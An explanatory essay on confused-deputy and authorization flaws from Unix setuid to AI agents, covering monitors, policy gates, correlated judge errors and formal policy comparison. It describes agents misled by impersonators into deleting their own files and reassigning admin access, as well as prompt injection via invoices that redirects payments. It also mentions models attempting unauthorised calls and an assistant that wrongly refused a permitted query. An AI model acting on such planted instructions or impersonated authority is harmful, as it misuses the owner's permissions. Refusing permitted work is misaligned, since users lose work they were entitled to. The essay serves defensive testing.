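1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run, in a system directory. Engineers wanted it to record statistics in a file there, so they gave it permission to write to files in that directory, whoever was running it.
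2. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user with no right to change them gave the name of the billing file.
4. The compiler passed this name to the operating system, which checked whether the compiler could write there. It could, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had permissions from two sources, the engineers and the user, but it could not specify which to use for each file. It needed the engineers' permission to write the statistics, but should have used only the user's permission to write the debugging output.

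Checking file names in the compiler would not have solved this, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some people had a right to write in the system directory. Banning the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy pointed out that the code for debugging output was correct when written, and became wrong only when the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission.

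Tymshare added a system call with which a program could choose between its two authorities. This was enough for the compiler, but some other programs turned out to need more than two, and not all of the authorities concerned files. Hardy preferred *capabilities*. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and couldn't give it one for the billing file without having one. The compiler would hold its own capability for the statistics. (Hardy was not a neutral judge, having helped to build an operating system on this principle.)

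An agent that can issue refunds is in much the same position as the compiler. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three sets of software for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. In all three, developers choose which tools a model can call. By default, none of them checks whether the particular values in a call, such as the account that will receive a payment, are authorised. A check on the format doesn't help, because an attacker's account number is a perfectly good account number. Developers can add such a check themselves, so the finding concerns the defaults and not every product built on them. (The "capability" in the title is just access to a tool, which is close to the opposite of what Hardy meant.)

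In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker. Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the attacker's account was not on a list that the operator had written in advance and the model couldn't change. In a related test, twelve cheaper models attempted unauthorised calls in 60.3% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models did so in 18.9%.

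ScopeGate's published procedure checks the tool, the values, the amount and a key that guards against repeated requests, but not who made the request. It blocks a payout to an account that isn't on the approved list. If two customers' accounts are both on the list, however, it can't determine which customer is entitled to a refund unless the operator loads separate rules for each.

### One identity call with two meanings

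Tymshare's repair relied on a program being able to choose whose authority it uses. Unix systems have calls for this, but *Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) found that the same calls had different meanings on different systems.

A running program on Unix has three user IDs. The *real* ID identifies its owner, the *effective* ID determines most of what it may access, and the *saved* ID stores an earlier ID that it can switch back to. Root, the administrator account with ID 0, may access everything. A mail program might start with root's rights because it has to write to a protected queue, and should give them up before it does anything risky. To give them up permanently, it must set all three IDs to a user other than root. If root remains as the saved ID, an attacker who takes over the program can get root's rights back.

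The researchers compared then-current versions of Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD, which all had a call named `setuid`. Suppose Alice runs a program that has root's rights but has temporarily set them aside. The program then calls `setuid` with Alice's ID, which is meant to give up root permanently.

| | Real ID | Effective ID | Saved ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Alice | Alice | root |
| After it, on FreeBSD | Alice | Alice | Alice |
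| After it, on Linux or Solaris | Alice | Alice | root |

The call returns the same success code on every system. FreeBSD always changed all three IDs. Linux and Solaris normally did so only if the effective ID was root, and otherwise changed only the effective ID. Much of the confusion came from the POSIX standard for Unix systems, which gave extra power to programs with "appropriate privileges" and left each system to define the phrase.

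Chen and colleagues began by reading the source code of each system's kernel, which was slow and led to mistakes, so they wrote a program to build a model of each system automatically. A state of the model is a triple (r, e, s) of real, effective and saved IDs. Each ID is a 32-bit number, which gives

(2³²)³ = 2⁹⁶

possible states, far too many to try. But the kernels treat all ordinary users alike. They only copy IDs, set them to zero, and compare them with zero or with each other, so (100, 100, 100) behaves exactly like (200, 200, 200). With root and one ordinary user, only 2³ = 8 states remain. The program put a process into each state, made every possible call from it and recorded the state that resulted. The whole procedure took a few seconds.

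The researchers proposed comparing two systems by running models of them side by side from the same starting state. If a sequence of calls leaves the models in different states, it means different things on the two systems, and a simple search can find every such difference. The method assumes that nothing outside the recorded state affects the result. The researchers checked this assumption by reading the kernels' code, and had to add a separate privilege setting to the state for Linux.

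The researchers used the models to correct several mistakes in their handmade description and to find errors in the Linux and FreeBSD manuals. The models also revealed a bug in the Linux kernel that could leave a program with root's access to files after it had removed root from all three IDs. However, one sentence in the paper contradicts its diagrams by grouping Linux with FreeBSD instead of Solaris.

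Because of these differences, older versions of the mail program Sendmail had two security flaws. In both, the program tried to give up a privilege permanently and received a success code, but kept the privilege in its saved ID. The researchers advised programmers to check the IDs after every call meant to change them. They also proposed replacing these calls with three functions that match what a programmer wants to do: drop a privilege temporarily, drop it permanently, or restore it.

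### Identifiers that don't identify one person

An application can also misidentify a user even when the login system works as designed. Azure AD, Microsoft's login service for organisations, gives an application a signed token with facts about the user, such as an email address. According to Microsoft's *Potential Risk of Privilege Escalation in Azure AD Applications* (2023), some applications used this address to decide whose account to open. But an administrator at one organisation could give a user an email address belonging to somebody at another, and Azure AD did not guarantee that anyone had verified it. An application that served both organisations could then let that user into the other person's account.

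The token was genuine and contained the address on record. The mistake was to treat contact information as an identity. Let k(a, t) be the value by which an application recognises account a at time t. The application needs

k(a, t) = k(b, t′) ⇒ a = b

for all accounts a and b and all times t and t′. An email address can break this condition because two accounts have the same address at once, or because an address passes from one person to another.

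Microsoft advised developers never to use email addresses for authorisation, and began leaving unverified addresses out of the tokens for most applications. Moving to a unique, permanent identifier takes work, because an application may have indexed all its users by email. Microsoft therefore lets developers turn the protection off if it would stop people logging in, though it warns that this exposes accounts to takeover. Eric Woodruff, of the security company Semperis, still found the problem in 9 of 104 applications, and then in 2 of another 38 tested in October and November 2025, more than two years after the advisory. Overall, about 8% of the applications he tested were affected.

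Mistaken identity is more serious with agents because they can act on it immediately. *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026) reports a flaw that let an attacker with only an employee's email address impersonate that employee and trigger agents' actions.

A model that works out for itself who is speaking is even easier to mislead. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed a group of agents for two weeks over email and Discord. Each agent had an *owner*, who set it up and controlled it. In one test, someone else changed their Discord display name to the owner's. The agent detected this in the channel where they had already been talking, because the account's user ID had not changed. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative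 access. The host could have prevented this by comparing the user ID with the owner's before every such action, instead of relying on the model.

Asking for confirmation is no substitute for this check. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes another test in the same study, in which an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the non-owner who had requested it. Such an answer doesn't establish that anyone with authority has agreed, and neither does a confirmation flag that the model can set itself. In a third test, two agents were rightly suspicious of an email, but they checked with the owner through a Discord account that might have been compromised. The study collects individual cases, so it doesn't show how often agents make these mistakes.

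### A database that couldn't tell employees apart

The software consultancy Evil Martians runs its business on an internal application with an AI assistant called Ocean. Ocean answers employees' plain-language questions by writing queries in SQL, the usual language for databases. *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (Platonov and Turner, 2026) describes how Ocean could reveal confidential reviews of colleagues even though nobody had attacked it.

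The application identified each employee at login, and its written policies determined which records that person could reach through its pages. Ocean queried the database directly, bypassing these policies. The database had no separate accounts for employees, so it treated every query as coming from the application, which could read everything.

Ocean could run only queries that read data, and the developers had thought this was enough because much of the data was open to the whole company. Then the company moved its peer reviews into the application, and the chief executive asked whether Ocean could reveal them. The developers weren't sure, so they tested it on demonstration data by asking for the active reviews with comments and scores. Because the restriction only prevented changes to the data, Ocean returned everything they had asked for, plus the names of the reviewers.

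Platonov and Turner recognise this as a confused deputy. Hardy's user named a file they had no right to change, but an employee could ask Ocean a reasonable question in good faith and still receive a colleague's scores.

The developers considered taking SQL away from Ocean, but that would have removed most of its value. Copying the access rules into the database would have created a second version to maintain, and automatically rewriting each query to include them would have made privacy depend on a homemade rewriting program. They decided to apply the application's own policies to Ocean's queries. For a person p and a table T, the policy specifies the rows that p may see through Ocean and the columns that Ocean may reveal. A query on a restricted table can return only data in

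Rows(p, T) × Cols(T).

For peer reviews, the model can read only the rows for active assignments in which the logged-in user, p, is the reviewer. The columns include names and dates but no comments, scores or private notes. The model chooses which data to request, but the application sets p from the login, so the model can't get more data by naming another user in its request.

Ocean can still write SQL, but only for tables that are open to everybody. A parser enforces this limit by identifying the tables in each query, but it follows the grammar of a different database from the one that runs the query. The same arrangement caused trouble between coding agents and Bash. The developers reduced the risk by limiting Ocean to a tested subset of SQL that both databases share. Any table without a declared policy is unavailable, so forgetting to write one causes a false block rather than a leak.

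When the developers repeated their test, Ocean returned two review assignments and none of the content. The fix is stricter than necessary, because the list of columns is the same for everyone. One of the two reviews was already complete, but Ocean couldn't show the comments even to the reviewer, who had presumably written them.

Ocean also became too cautious. When somebody asked for all the reviews in progress in the company, it replied that it had no tool for seeing them. The developers had to specify in its instructions that "all" means all the rows this person may see. They now run fourteen tests with a live model to check that Ocean respects the limits and still answers useful questions. The tests cover only failures the developers had already thought of, but the limits are ordinary code and don't depend on what the model does.

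### Influence confused with authority

An agent that inherits a person's permissions can do only what that person may do, but someone who writes a document the agent reads can still direct it within those limits. For example, a manager's agent might process an invoice that contains a hidden instruction to pay someone else. If the manager may make such payments, the instruction will run with the manager's permissions.

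Some guards therefore look for signs that outside text influenced an action. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a guard that first identifies which parts of the agent's context most influenced the proposed action. A language model then uses written rules to judge whether those parts contain planted instructions.

Ahad and colleagues' study of AttriGuard also tested AgentWatcher on the same 24 matched cases, six each for sending money, sending an email, adding a person to a calendar event and adding a person to a Slack workspace. The guard judged both the authorised action, such as paying Alice, and the unauthorised one, such as paying Mallory. The researchers also varied whether the outside text agreed or conflicted with the user's request.

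| Outside text | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 4 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Conflicted with the user | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

When the text matched the user's instructions, the guard separated authorised from unauthorised actions fairly well. When the text conflicted with them, the guard's answer no longer depended on whether the user had authorised the action. This may be because it had correctly detected a planted instruction, which was present whether the agent proposed to pay Alice or Mallory. Stopping everything may be sensible during an attempted hijacking, but it could also let anyone who can put text in front of the agent interrupt the user's work, even if the agent ignores the text.

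The test was small and measured only the guard's decisions, not what the agent did next. In a separate comparison on 200 inputs, turning AgentWatcher on reduced successful attacks from 16% to 0%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 60% to 28%.

Ahad and colleagues found a similar confusion in a numerical score that compares how strongly the user's request and the outside text each support an action. They moved one necessary detail, such as Alice's account number, from the user's request to the result of a legitimate lookup. The payment was identical, but its score became more like that of an attack in all 24 cases with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. When the threshold was set so that no authorised actions were flagged, the score caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with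 one model and 18 of 48 with the other.

Influence is still useful evidence of authority, but it is a mistake to use it as the only test. The unauthorised actions looked more like attacks on average, and in live runs of 14 tasks with conflicting text, AttriGuard reduced the unauthorised outcome from 17 of 70 runs to 2.

A test of authority would have to establish who may decide each part of the action. For the payment to Alice, the user chooses the recipient and the amount, and the bank's records may supply her account number. A payment to Mallory then fails the test because the user did not choose Mallory as the recipient, regardless of how much the outside text influenced the agent. The test is harder to apply when the instruction is broad. A manager who asks an agent to pay the invoices in an inbox has let the invoices determine the recipients and amounts, so the agent or another layer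 has to find out who wrote each one.

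## Finding mismatches by testing layers against each other

Many of the mismatches described so far were discovered only after somebody had lost data or money. *Differential testing* is a way to look for them beforehand. A tester gives the same input to two or more components and examines every difference in their outputs. When Chen and colleagues studied Unix user IDs, they could test exhaustively because only eight states mattered. Few layers are that simple, so testers usually have to choose which inputs to try.

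For the layers around an agent, the procedure has six steps:

1. Generate inputs. Each one is a tool call plus a starting state.
2. Run every layer separately, with the information it would have in real use. In a chain, a block by one layer would hide the answers of the layers after it.
3. Collect the cases in which the answers differ.
4. Settle each case by carrying out the call in a disposable copy of the system, as *ParseGap* did with shell commands, and comparing what changed with the intended policy.
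5. Reduce the case by removing parts of the input for as long as the disagreement remains. What is left usually points to the cause, and it shows which cases are duplicates.
6. Keep the reduced case and its correct answer as a regression test, and run it again whenever anybody changes a layer.

The fourth step is necessary because a disagreement doesn't show which layer is wrong, and sometimes neither is. For example, a policy engine that enforces a refund limit should block a refund over the limit, while a monitor that looks for data loss should allow it. The test should therefore compare the layers on something they should both classify the same way, such as whether a call destroys data. Even then, the test can show that a file is gone, but someone still has to decide whether the policy forbids losing it.

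### Certificates made from parts of other certificates

Before a browser trusts a secure website, it checks the site's certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. One authority signs the certificate, and another may vouch for that authority, so the browser has to check a chain of certificates. The rules for these checks fill several long documents. Yet *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014) found that the developers of six widely used programs that check certificates had tested them with between 9 and 64 certificates each.

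The researchers scanned the internet for real certificates, collected 243,246 of them and recombined their parts. They didn't use random text because a program would reject it as unreadable before reaching the interesting checks. Each field of a new certificate, called a *frankencert*, came from a different, randomly chosen original. Rare values were as likely to appear as common ones, and the generator added some artificial values. It then signed each frankencert with the key of an authority that all the tested programs trusted. The frankencerts were therefore readable but often broke the rules in ways that no real certificate did.

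The researchers generated 8,127,600 frankencerts and found 208 distinct patterns of disagreement, which they traced by hand to 15 root causes. Several were serious. One program ignored the limits an authority can place on those below it. In another, GnuTLS, a mismatch between two settings meant that a program intended to accept an obsolete type of certificate only from authorities the user already trusted would accept it from others too. None of the 243,246 real certificates triggered that fault. A few disagreements were harmless because the standard left the choice to the developer.

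Testers shouldn't settle disagreements by a vote, because the majority can be wrong. In one case, most of the programs rejected an unusual chain that the standard explicitly permits. Only GnuTLS and MatrixSSL accepted it, and MatrixSSL did so only because it ignored the type of limit in question.

Programs can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. Brubaker and colleagues compared the reasons for rejection as well as the verdicts, and found that when a certificate had both expired and come from an untrusted issuer, some browsers warned only about the expiry. Users tend to dismiss that warning. The same comparison would be useful for agents. If a monitor blocks a call because it contains the word "delete" and a policy engine blocks it because the path is protected, they will probably disagree about the next call that overwrites a protected file.

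### Deciding which differences matter

Many websites put a gateway in front of the server that produces the pages. The gateway blocks some requests and forwards the rest, often sending several people's requests along one connection. If the gateway and the server locate the end of a request differently, a sender can hide a second request inside the first, and the gateway will forward it without checking it.

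*The HTTP Garden* (Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2024) assembled 32 web servers and 19 gateways and caches to look for such disagreements. Each server reported how it had parsed a request, and each gateway sent its output to a program that returned it unchanged. Earlier tools had mostly examined what gateways forwarded, so they could miss faults in the servers.

The Garden starts with a few requests and alters them repeatedly. For some of the servers, it records which parts of the program each request exercises, and it keeps altering the requests that exercise new combinations of parts. Once a request has caused a disagreement, the Garden stops altering it, because further changes would keep producing variations of the same fault.

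Web servers disagree constantly, but usually in ways that don't matter, so the researchers used two filters. A disagreement is *meaningful* if it remains after allowing for choices that the standard leaves open. It is *durable* if at least one gateway passes the request on in a form that still makes servers disagree. The Garden then groups the remaining requests by which servers disagree with which, since requests with the same pattern probably share a cause.

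Kallus and colleagues found 122 discrepancies, 68 of which developers had fixed by publication. They judged 39 of the 122 exploitable. Whether a discrepancy is exploitable depends on which gateways are in the collection, however, and a harmless one can become exploitable when somebody releases a new gateway. Kallus and colleagues therefore hold every party responsible for following the standard. The developers of one gateway, HAProxy, changed it to protect a faulty server behind it, even though HAProxy already followed the standard.

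The researchers' experience also supports keeping old cases as regression tests. Google and Akamai each responded to one report by changing how their gateways treated the offending requests. The researchers then tried further variations in the Garden and found that neither change stopped the attack. A regression test should therefore include close variants of the original case, because a developer may fix only the example in the report.

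### A format with no specification

Many developers share machine-learning models as files in Python's *pickle* format. Loading such a file can run any code its author put there, so sites such as Hugging Face scan the files first. The scanners rely on one of Python's three programs for reading pickles, while the other two load the file. The checker (the scanner) and the executor (the loader) therefore use different parsers, as in Apple's entitlements system. Unlike certificates, pickles have no official specification, so nobody can look up which program is right.

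In *PICKLEFUZZER*, Applegate and Kellas (2026) worked out a grammar for the format from the three programs' code and used it to generate short, valid pickles at random. They compared whether each program reported an error and, for the two loaders, what was in memory afterwards. In a week, PickleFuzzer produced more than 42 million inputs on which the programs differed. These reflected 13 distinct discrepancies, all of which it found in the first six minutes. A 12-hour run with larger inputs found one more. Four of the 14 could let a malicious file past a scanner.

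A 12-hour run with different limits soon found another discrepancy, so the remaining days of the long run showed mainly that this generator had stopped finding new ones, not that few were left. A researcher who spent about 60 hours reading the code without knowing PickleFuzzer's results also found 14 discrepancies, ten of them the same and four new. The paper marks one of the new ones as relevant to security.

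### Comparing a tool's description with its code

An agent chooses a tool by its description, but the server runs the tool's code. A tester can't run a description to compare it with the code, but a language model can read both and look for differences. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to tools that use the Model Context Protocol.

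They describe a tool T by what it does (its functionality, Φ) and what else it changes (its effects on its surroundings, Ψ). Each has a version claimed in the description and an actual version in the code. The tool is inconsistent if

(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim).

A tool's description must match its functionality exactly, but it may also mention effects that never occur. For example, a search tool is inconsistent with its description if it uploads the user's query and the description omits this, whereas a description that mentions an upload the tool never makes is overcautious but acceptable.

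The program DCIChecker collects a tool's main function, the functions it calls up to three levels down, and any sensitive operations. It then asks a language model whether the tool's description and code are consistent and, separately, whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, even only about the type of inconsistency, the model receives both sets of reasons and makes a final decision. Two of the researchers checked the results for 400 real tools, and a third settled their disagreements.

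| Question to the model | Alarms that were correct | Inconsistent tools found |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent?" only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| "Inconsistent?" only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, then arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The model's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked to confirm consistency, it missed more than half of the inconsistent tools, and when asked to find inconsistency, it raised many false alarms. The two wordings produced different answers for 153 of the 400 tools. The complete procedure judged 96.75% of all 400 correctly.

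The 97.5% figure overstates DCIChecker's performance in ordinary use, because half of the 400 tools were ones it had already called inconsistent, and such tools are a small minority in practice. Of the 200 it had called consistent, five (2.5%) were actually inconsistent. If the same share holds for all the tools it called consistent, it missed about 380 inconsistent tools and found about 83% of them. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only five errors.

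In the full survey, DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and flagged 1,907 (9.93%) as inconsistent. But 2,170 tools had no description to compare, so the share among the 17,030 with valid pairs was 11.2%. Correcting for the errors in the sample raises this to roughly 13%. Of the 2,214 servers, 183 accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools.

Most of these tools are inconvenient rather than dangerous. The most common fault, in 35.4% of cases, was a description of something the code couldn't do. Undeclared effects were the main fault in 24.8%, or about 2.8% of the tools with valid pairs. These are more worrying for oversight, because a monitor or policy author who relies on the description won't know about the effect. The survey covered only servers written in Python, and the researchers read the code without running it, so the mismatches are between the descriptions and a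 reading of the code. Running the tools would provide better evidence of their effects, though only for the inputs tried.

### Errors that both layers make

Suppose that testers put 1,000 calls through a monitor and a policy engine. Sixty of the calls are destructive. The monitor misses 12 of them, the policy engine misses 9, and 6 of the misses are the same calls. For simplicity, neither layer stops a harmless call. The 60 destructive calls then divide as follows:

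| | Policy engine stops the call | Policy engine allows the call |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor stops the call | 45 | 3 |
| Monitor allows the call | 6 | 6 |

The layers disagree about 6 + 3 = 9 calls, and a comparison exposes all of these. It leaves 6 hidden, because both layers allow them. The same six would get through in real use, even though each call has to pass two checks. (Real layers also stop harmless calls. If each wrongly stopped a different 2% of the 940 harmless ones, the testers would have about 38 more disagreements to settle.)

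If the two layers' errors were independent, they would share only 60 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 1.8 misses on average. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the share of common errors as

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where FA stands for false agreement, p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. In the example, FA is 6/60 = 0.10, which makes ρ about 0.49. With the same error rates, the number of shared misses could be anything from 0 to 9, so knowing how accurate each layer is doesn't reveal how much they miss together.

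The overlap between two layers' catches gives a reliable estimate of the hidden errors only if the catches are independent, which the testers don't know. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice. The monitor caught 48 destructive calls and the policy engine caught 51, of which 45 were the same. The usual estimate of the total is 48 × 51 / 45 = 54.4. The two layers caught 54 different calls between them, so the estimate implies that they missed almost none, but they missed six. For PickleFuzzer and the human reviewer, the method gives 14 × 14 / 10, or about 20 discrepancies, of which they found 18. The true number is probably higher, because some discrepancies are likely to be hard for both to find.

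Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programmers who work separately make independent errors. Some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the results vote. Knight and Leveson gave one specification, for deciding whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, to 27 students at two universities. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. (Random tests of Cedar, AWS's policy language, compare it with a formal model for the same purpose.)

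Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 126 if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them.

The shared faults came from ordinary mistakes about difficult parts of the problem. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student overlooked the same arrangement of points. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of the shared faults. They questioned the practice of testing two versions against each other and assuming that matching outputs are correct. They also warned that their result might not extend to other applications.

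Comparing the layers around an agent is less likely to reveal a shared failure than comparing these programs. Each program had to produce 241 results per test, so two that failed on the same test could still give different wrong answers, and a comparison would show the difference. If a layer can only allow or stop a call, it has only one possible wrong answer, so two such layers that are both wrong will agree. Layers can also share an error even if they work in entirely different ways, as the monitor and the policy engine did in the earlier example of the overwritten report. Neither had received the information that a file already existed at that path.

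### Whether AI judges make the same mistakes

If two layers are both language models, their errors are often correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers to a question and compared their choices with trusted labels. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, they calculate an effective number of independent judges,

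n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The main panel had ten judges, made by pairing each of five small open-weight models with two styles of prompt. With a correlation of 0.206, the ten provided about as much independent evidence as 3.5 judges. This figure describes how precise the panel's average is, and doesn't mean that three or four judges would vote as accurately as the ten.

Better models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

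Choosing models from different developers seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, partly by reading the models' internal activity with simple classifiers. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family of models and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. The effect is small because, by the formula for FA, much of the overlap comes from the models' error rates. Choosing a more accurate judge can therefore help more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the other's.

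A weaker judge can still help find errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. Suppose a judge is wrong in 8% of cases. By the formula, comparing it with an equally good judge at a correlation of 0.56 exposes about 40% of its errors, and the two disagree in about 6.5% of all cases. Comparing it with a small model that is wrong in 34% of cases, at a correlation of 0.07, exposes about 55% of its errors, but the two disagree in 35% of cases, mostly because the small model is wrong. Checking that many disagreements may be worthwhile in a test where a program can settle them automatically, but it rarely is where a person has to.

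*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge, so even using a different type of AI system may not make errors independent. All these studies concern written answers and claims rather than agents' actions. The exact correlations may not carry over to monitors, but the studies are good reason not to assume that monitors' errors are independent.

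### When a layer's answers vary

A policy engine normally gives the same answer to the same request, but a language model may not, even at a *temperature* of zero. Temperature is the setting that controls randomness in the model's choice of words. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical comparisons at temperature zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the benchmark. For the main judge, the rate was about 5% overall, but about 40% on comparisons where its verdict changed at least once. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% in one older, smaller model and from 13.9% to 7.9% in another.

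DCIChecker used a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature zero to make its results reproducible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the least stable of Ayyagari's judges. The task and the service running the model were different, so DCIChecker's verdicts may change at a different rate, but some would probably change if somebody repeated the survey.

Testers therefore have to run each case several times. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for judges that rank models. The main judge's overall rankings were quite stable because the flips largely averaged out, but an agent's monitor has to judge each call correctly. Suppose the monitor stops a certain destructive call 80% of the time. A majority of five runs will usually record the call as stopped. But if an agent tries the call up to three times, and each verdict is independent, the call gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.8³,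 or 49%. Testers should report the 80% rate instead of the majority verdict.

Variation also produces disagreements unrelated to definitions. Two runs of that monitor have a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) of disagreeing on the call. Before attributing a disagreement to a mismatch between two layers, testers should check how often each layer disagrees with itself. Repetition doesn't correct consistent errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that repeating a judge's scoring made the estimated score more precise but left it biased.

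Paired cases can reveal some of those errors even when nobody knows the right answers. In one kind of pair, the wording changes but the verdict should stay the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) added irrelevant details, such as version numbers, to a safety policy, and 2.5% to 10.5% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Different models were sensitive to different rewordings, so a monitor's replacement may fail pairs that the original passed. These tests can raise false alarms when a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning, a cause listed in *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which reports about 560,000 tests of this general type on three language models.

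In the other kind of pair, the answer has to change. Gorbett and colleagues used opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, which we can tell without doing the arithmetic. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on how often they agree on a wrong answer. In the researchers' illustration, two models share errors on 10 of 100 pairs. On six of these, they contradict themselves, so the test detects the errors. On the other four, they both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the test can't distinguish from a correct answer. For a monitor, the claims could be "this call can be undone" and "this call cannot be undone". A better test would check whether the monitor gives different answers for the earlier pair of calls, which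 save the same text, one to an empty path and one over the only copy of a report.

Finally, testers need a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. In the example of 1,000 calls, the monitor and the policy engine agree on 991, or 99.1%. But a monitor that allowed everything would still agree with the policy engine on 949, because most calls are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, giving 0 for that monitor and 0.90 for the real one. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) uses a related measure, Fleiss' kappa, alongside the plain percentage to measure agreement across several runs of one judge.

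A tenth of the destructive calls passed both layers, despite a high kappa of 0.90. To find these six calls, testers have to examine calls that the layers agreed on. Both layers allowed 946 calls, and a random sample of 100 of them has only about an even chance of including any of the six. It would be better to have a program run all 946 in a disposable copy of the system and list the ones that deleted or overwrote something, so that people have to judge only those.

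## Finding mismatches with formal methods

A test can miss a mismatch between layers because nobody tried the input that causes it. With formal methods, people describe the layers mathematically, and a program checks whether a claim holds for every possible request. The conclusion applies to the real layers only if the description is accurate.

### A request that one layer allows and another stops

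Suppose two layers are supposed to stop an agent from deleting production storage. Layer A reads the tags on a storage volume and stops the deletion if the tag `tier` has the value "production". Layer B stops it if the volume belongs to an environment named "production". Each rule becomes a formula about a request x:

allow_A(x) = ¬(hasTag(x) ∧ tag(x) = "production")

allow_B(x) = (env(x) ≠ "production")

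To find a disagreement, a developer gives an SMT solver the formula

allow_A(x) ∧ ¬allow_B(x)

and the solver searches for a request that makes it true. One solution is a production volume with no tag. The author of layer A probably considered volumes tagged "production" and volumes tagged something else, but forgot that a tag can be missing. If the solver finds that no solution exists, layer A never allows anything that layer B stops. The developer then swaps the layers and repeats the query, because the first result covers only one direction.

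| Rules and assumptions | A allows, B stops | B allows, A stops |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | Production volume, no tag | Staging volume tagged "production" |
| A also stops untagged volumes | Production volume tagged "staging" | Staging volume, no tag |
| The same, assuming every tag matches its environment | None | Staging volume, no tag |
| The same, assuming also that every volume has a tag | None | None |

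Where several requests fit, the table shows one. The developer can change layer A to stop untagged volumes. The two assumptions are about how the company labels its storage, and the solver takes them as true.

If both layers check every deletion, layer B stops the call and the untagged production volume is safe. The volume is at risk on any route that only layer A guards. PocketOS lost its database because of this kind of difference between routes. Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard but not those made through its API.

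### Comparing two versions of a policy

The same kind of comparison can show what an edit to a policy has changed. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a program that does this with decision diagrams instead of an SMT solver. Each diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions about a request, ending in "permit", "deny" or "not applicable". Margrave merges the diagrams of two policies into one that shows which decisions changed, and how.

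In one example, a university lets faculty assign grades and lets students receive them. Somebody then adds teaching assistants and carelessly gives them every right that faculty have. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that the new version permits and the old one didn't. Four of them involve students' official grades, which the change should not have affected. An administrator can notice this without writing down any requirements beforehand, which is useful because few organisations have a complete list of them.

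Margrave can also check a policy against written requirements, and one of these checks exposed a mismatch between what a policy's author assumed and what the policy language allows. The requirement was that no student can assign an official grade. The check failed because XACML, the policy language, lets one request contain several actions. A student could ask to receive a grade and assign one in the same request, and the policy permitted the whole request because it permitted receiving. Fisler and colleagues added a constraint that each request contains a single action. This constraint removes the counterexample from the analysis but doesn't change the running system, so somebody must still make sure that real requests contain only one action.

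The researchers also tried Margrave on a working system for managing academic conferences. Loading the policy took about two seconds, and comparing two versions took two milliseconds. Some of the errors they found by checking the requirements came from their own model, and others appeared to be real bugs.

### Access policies in the cloud

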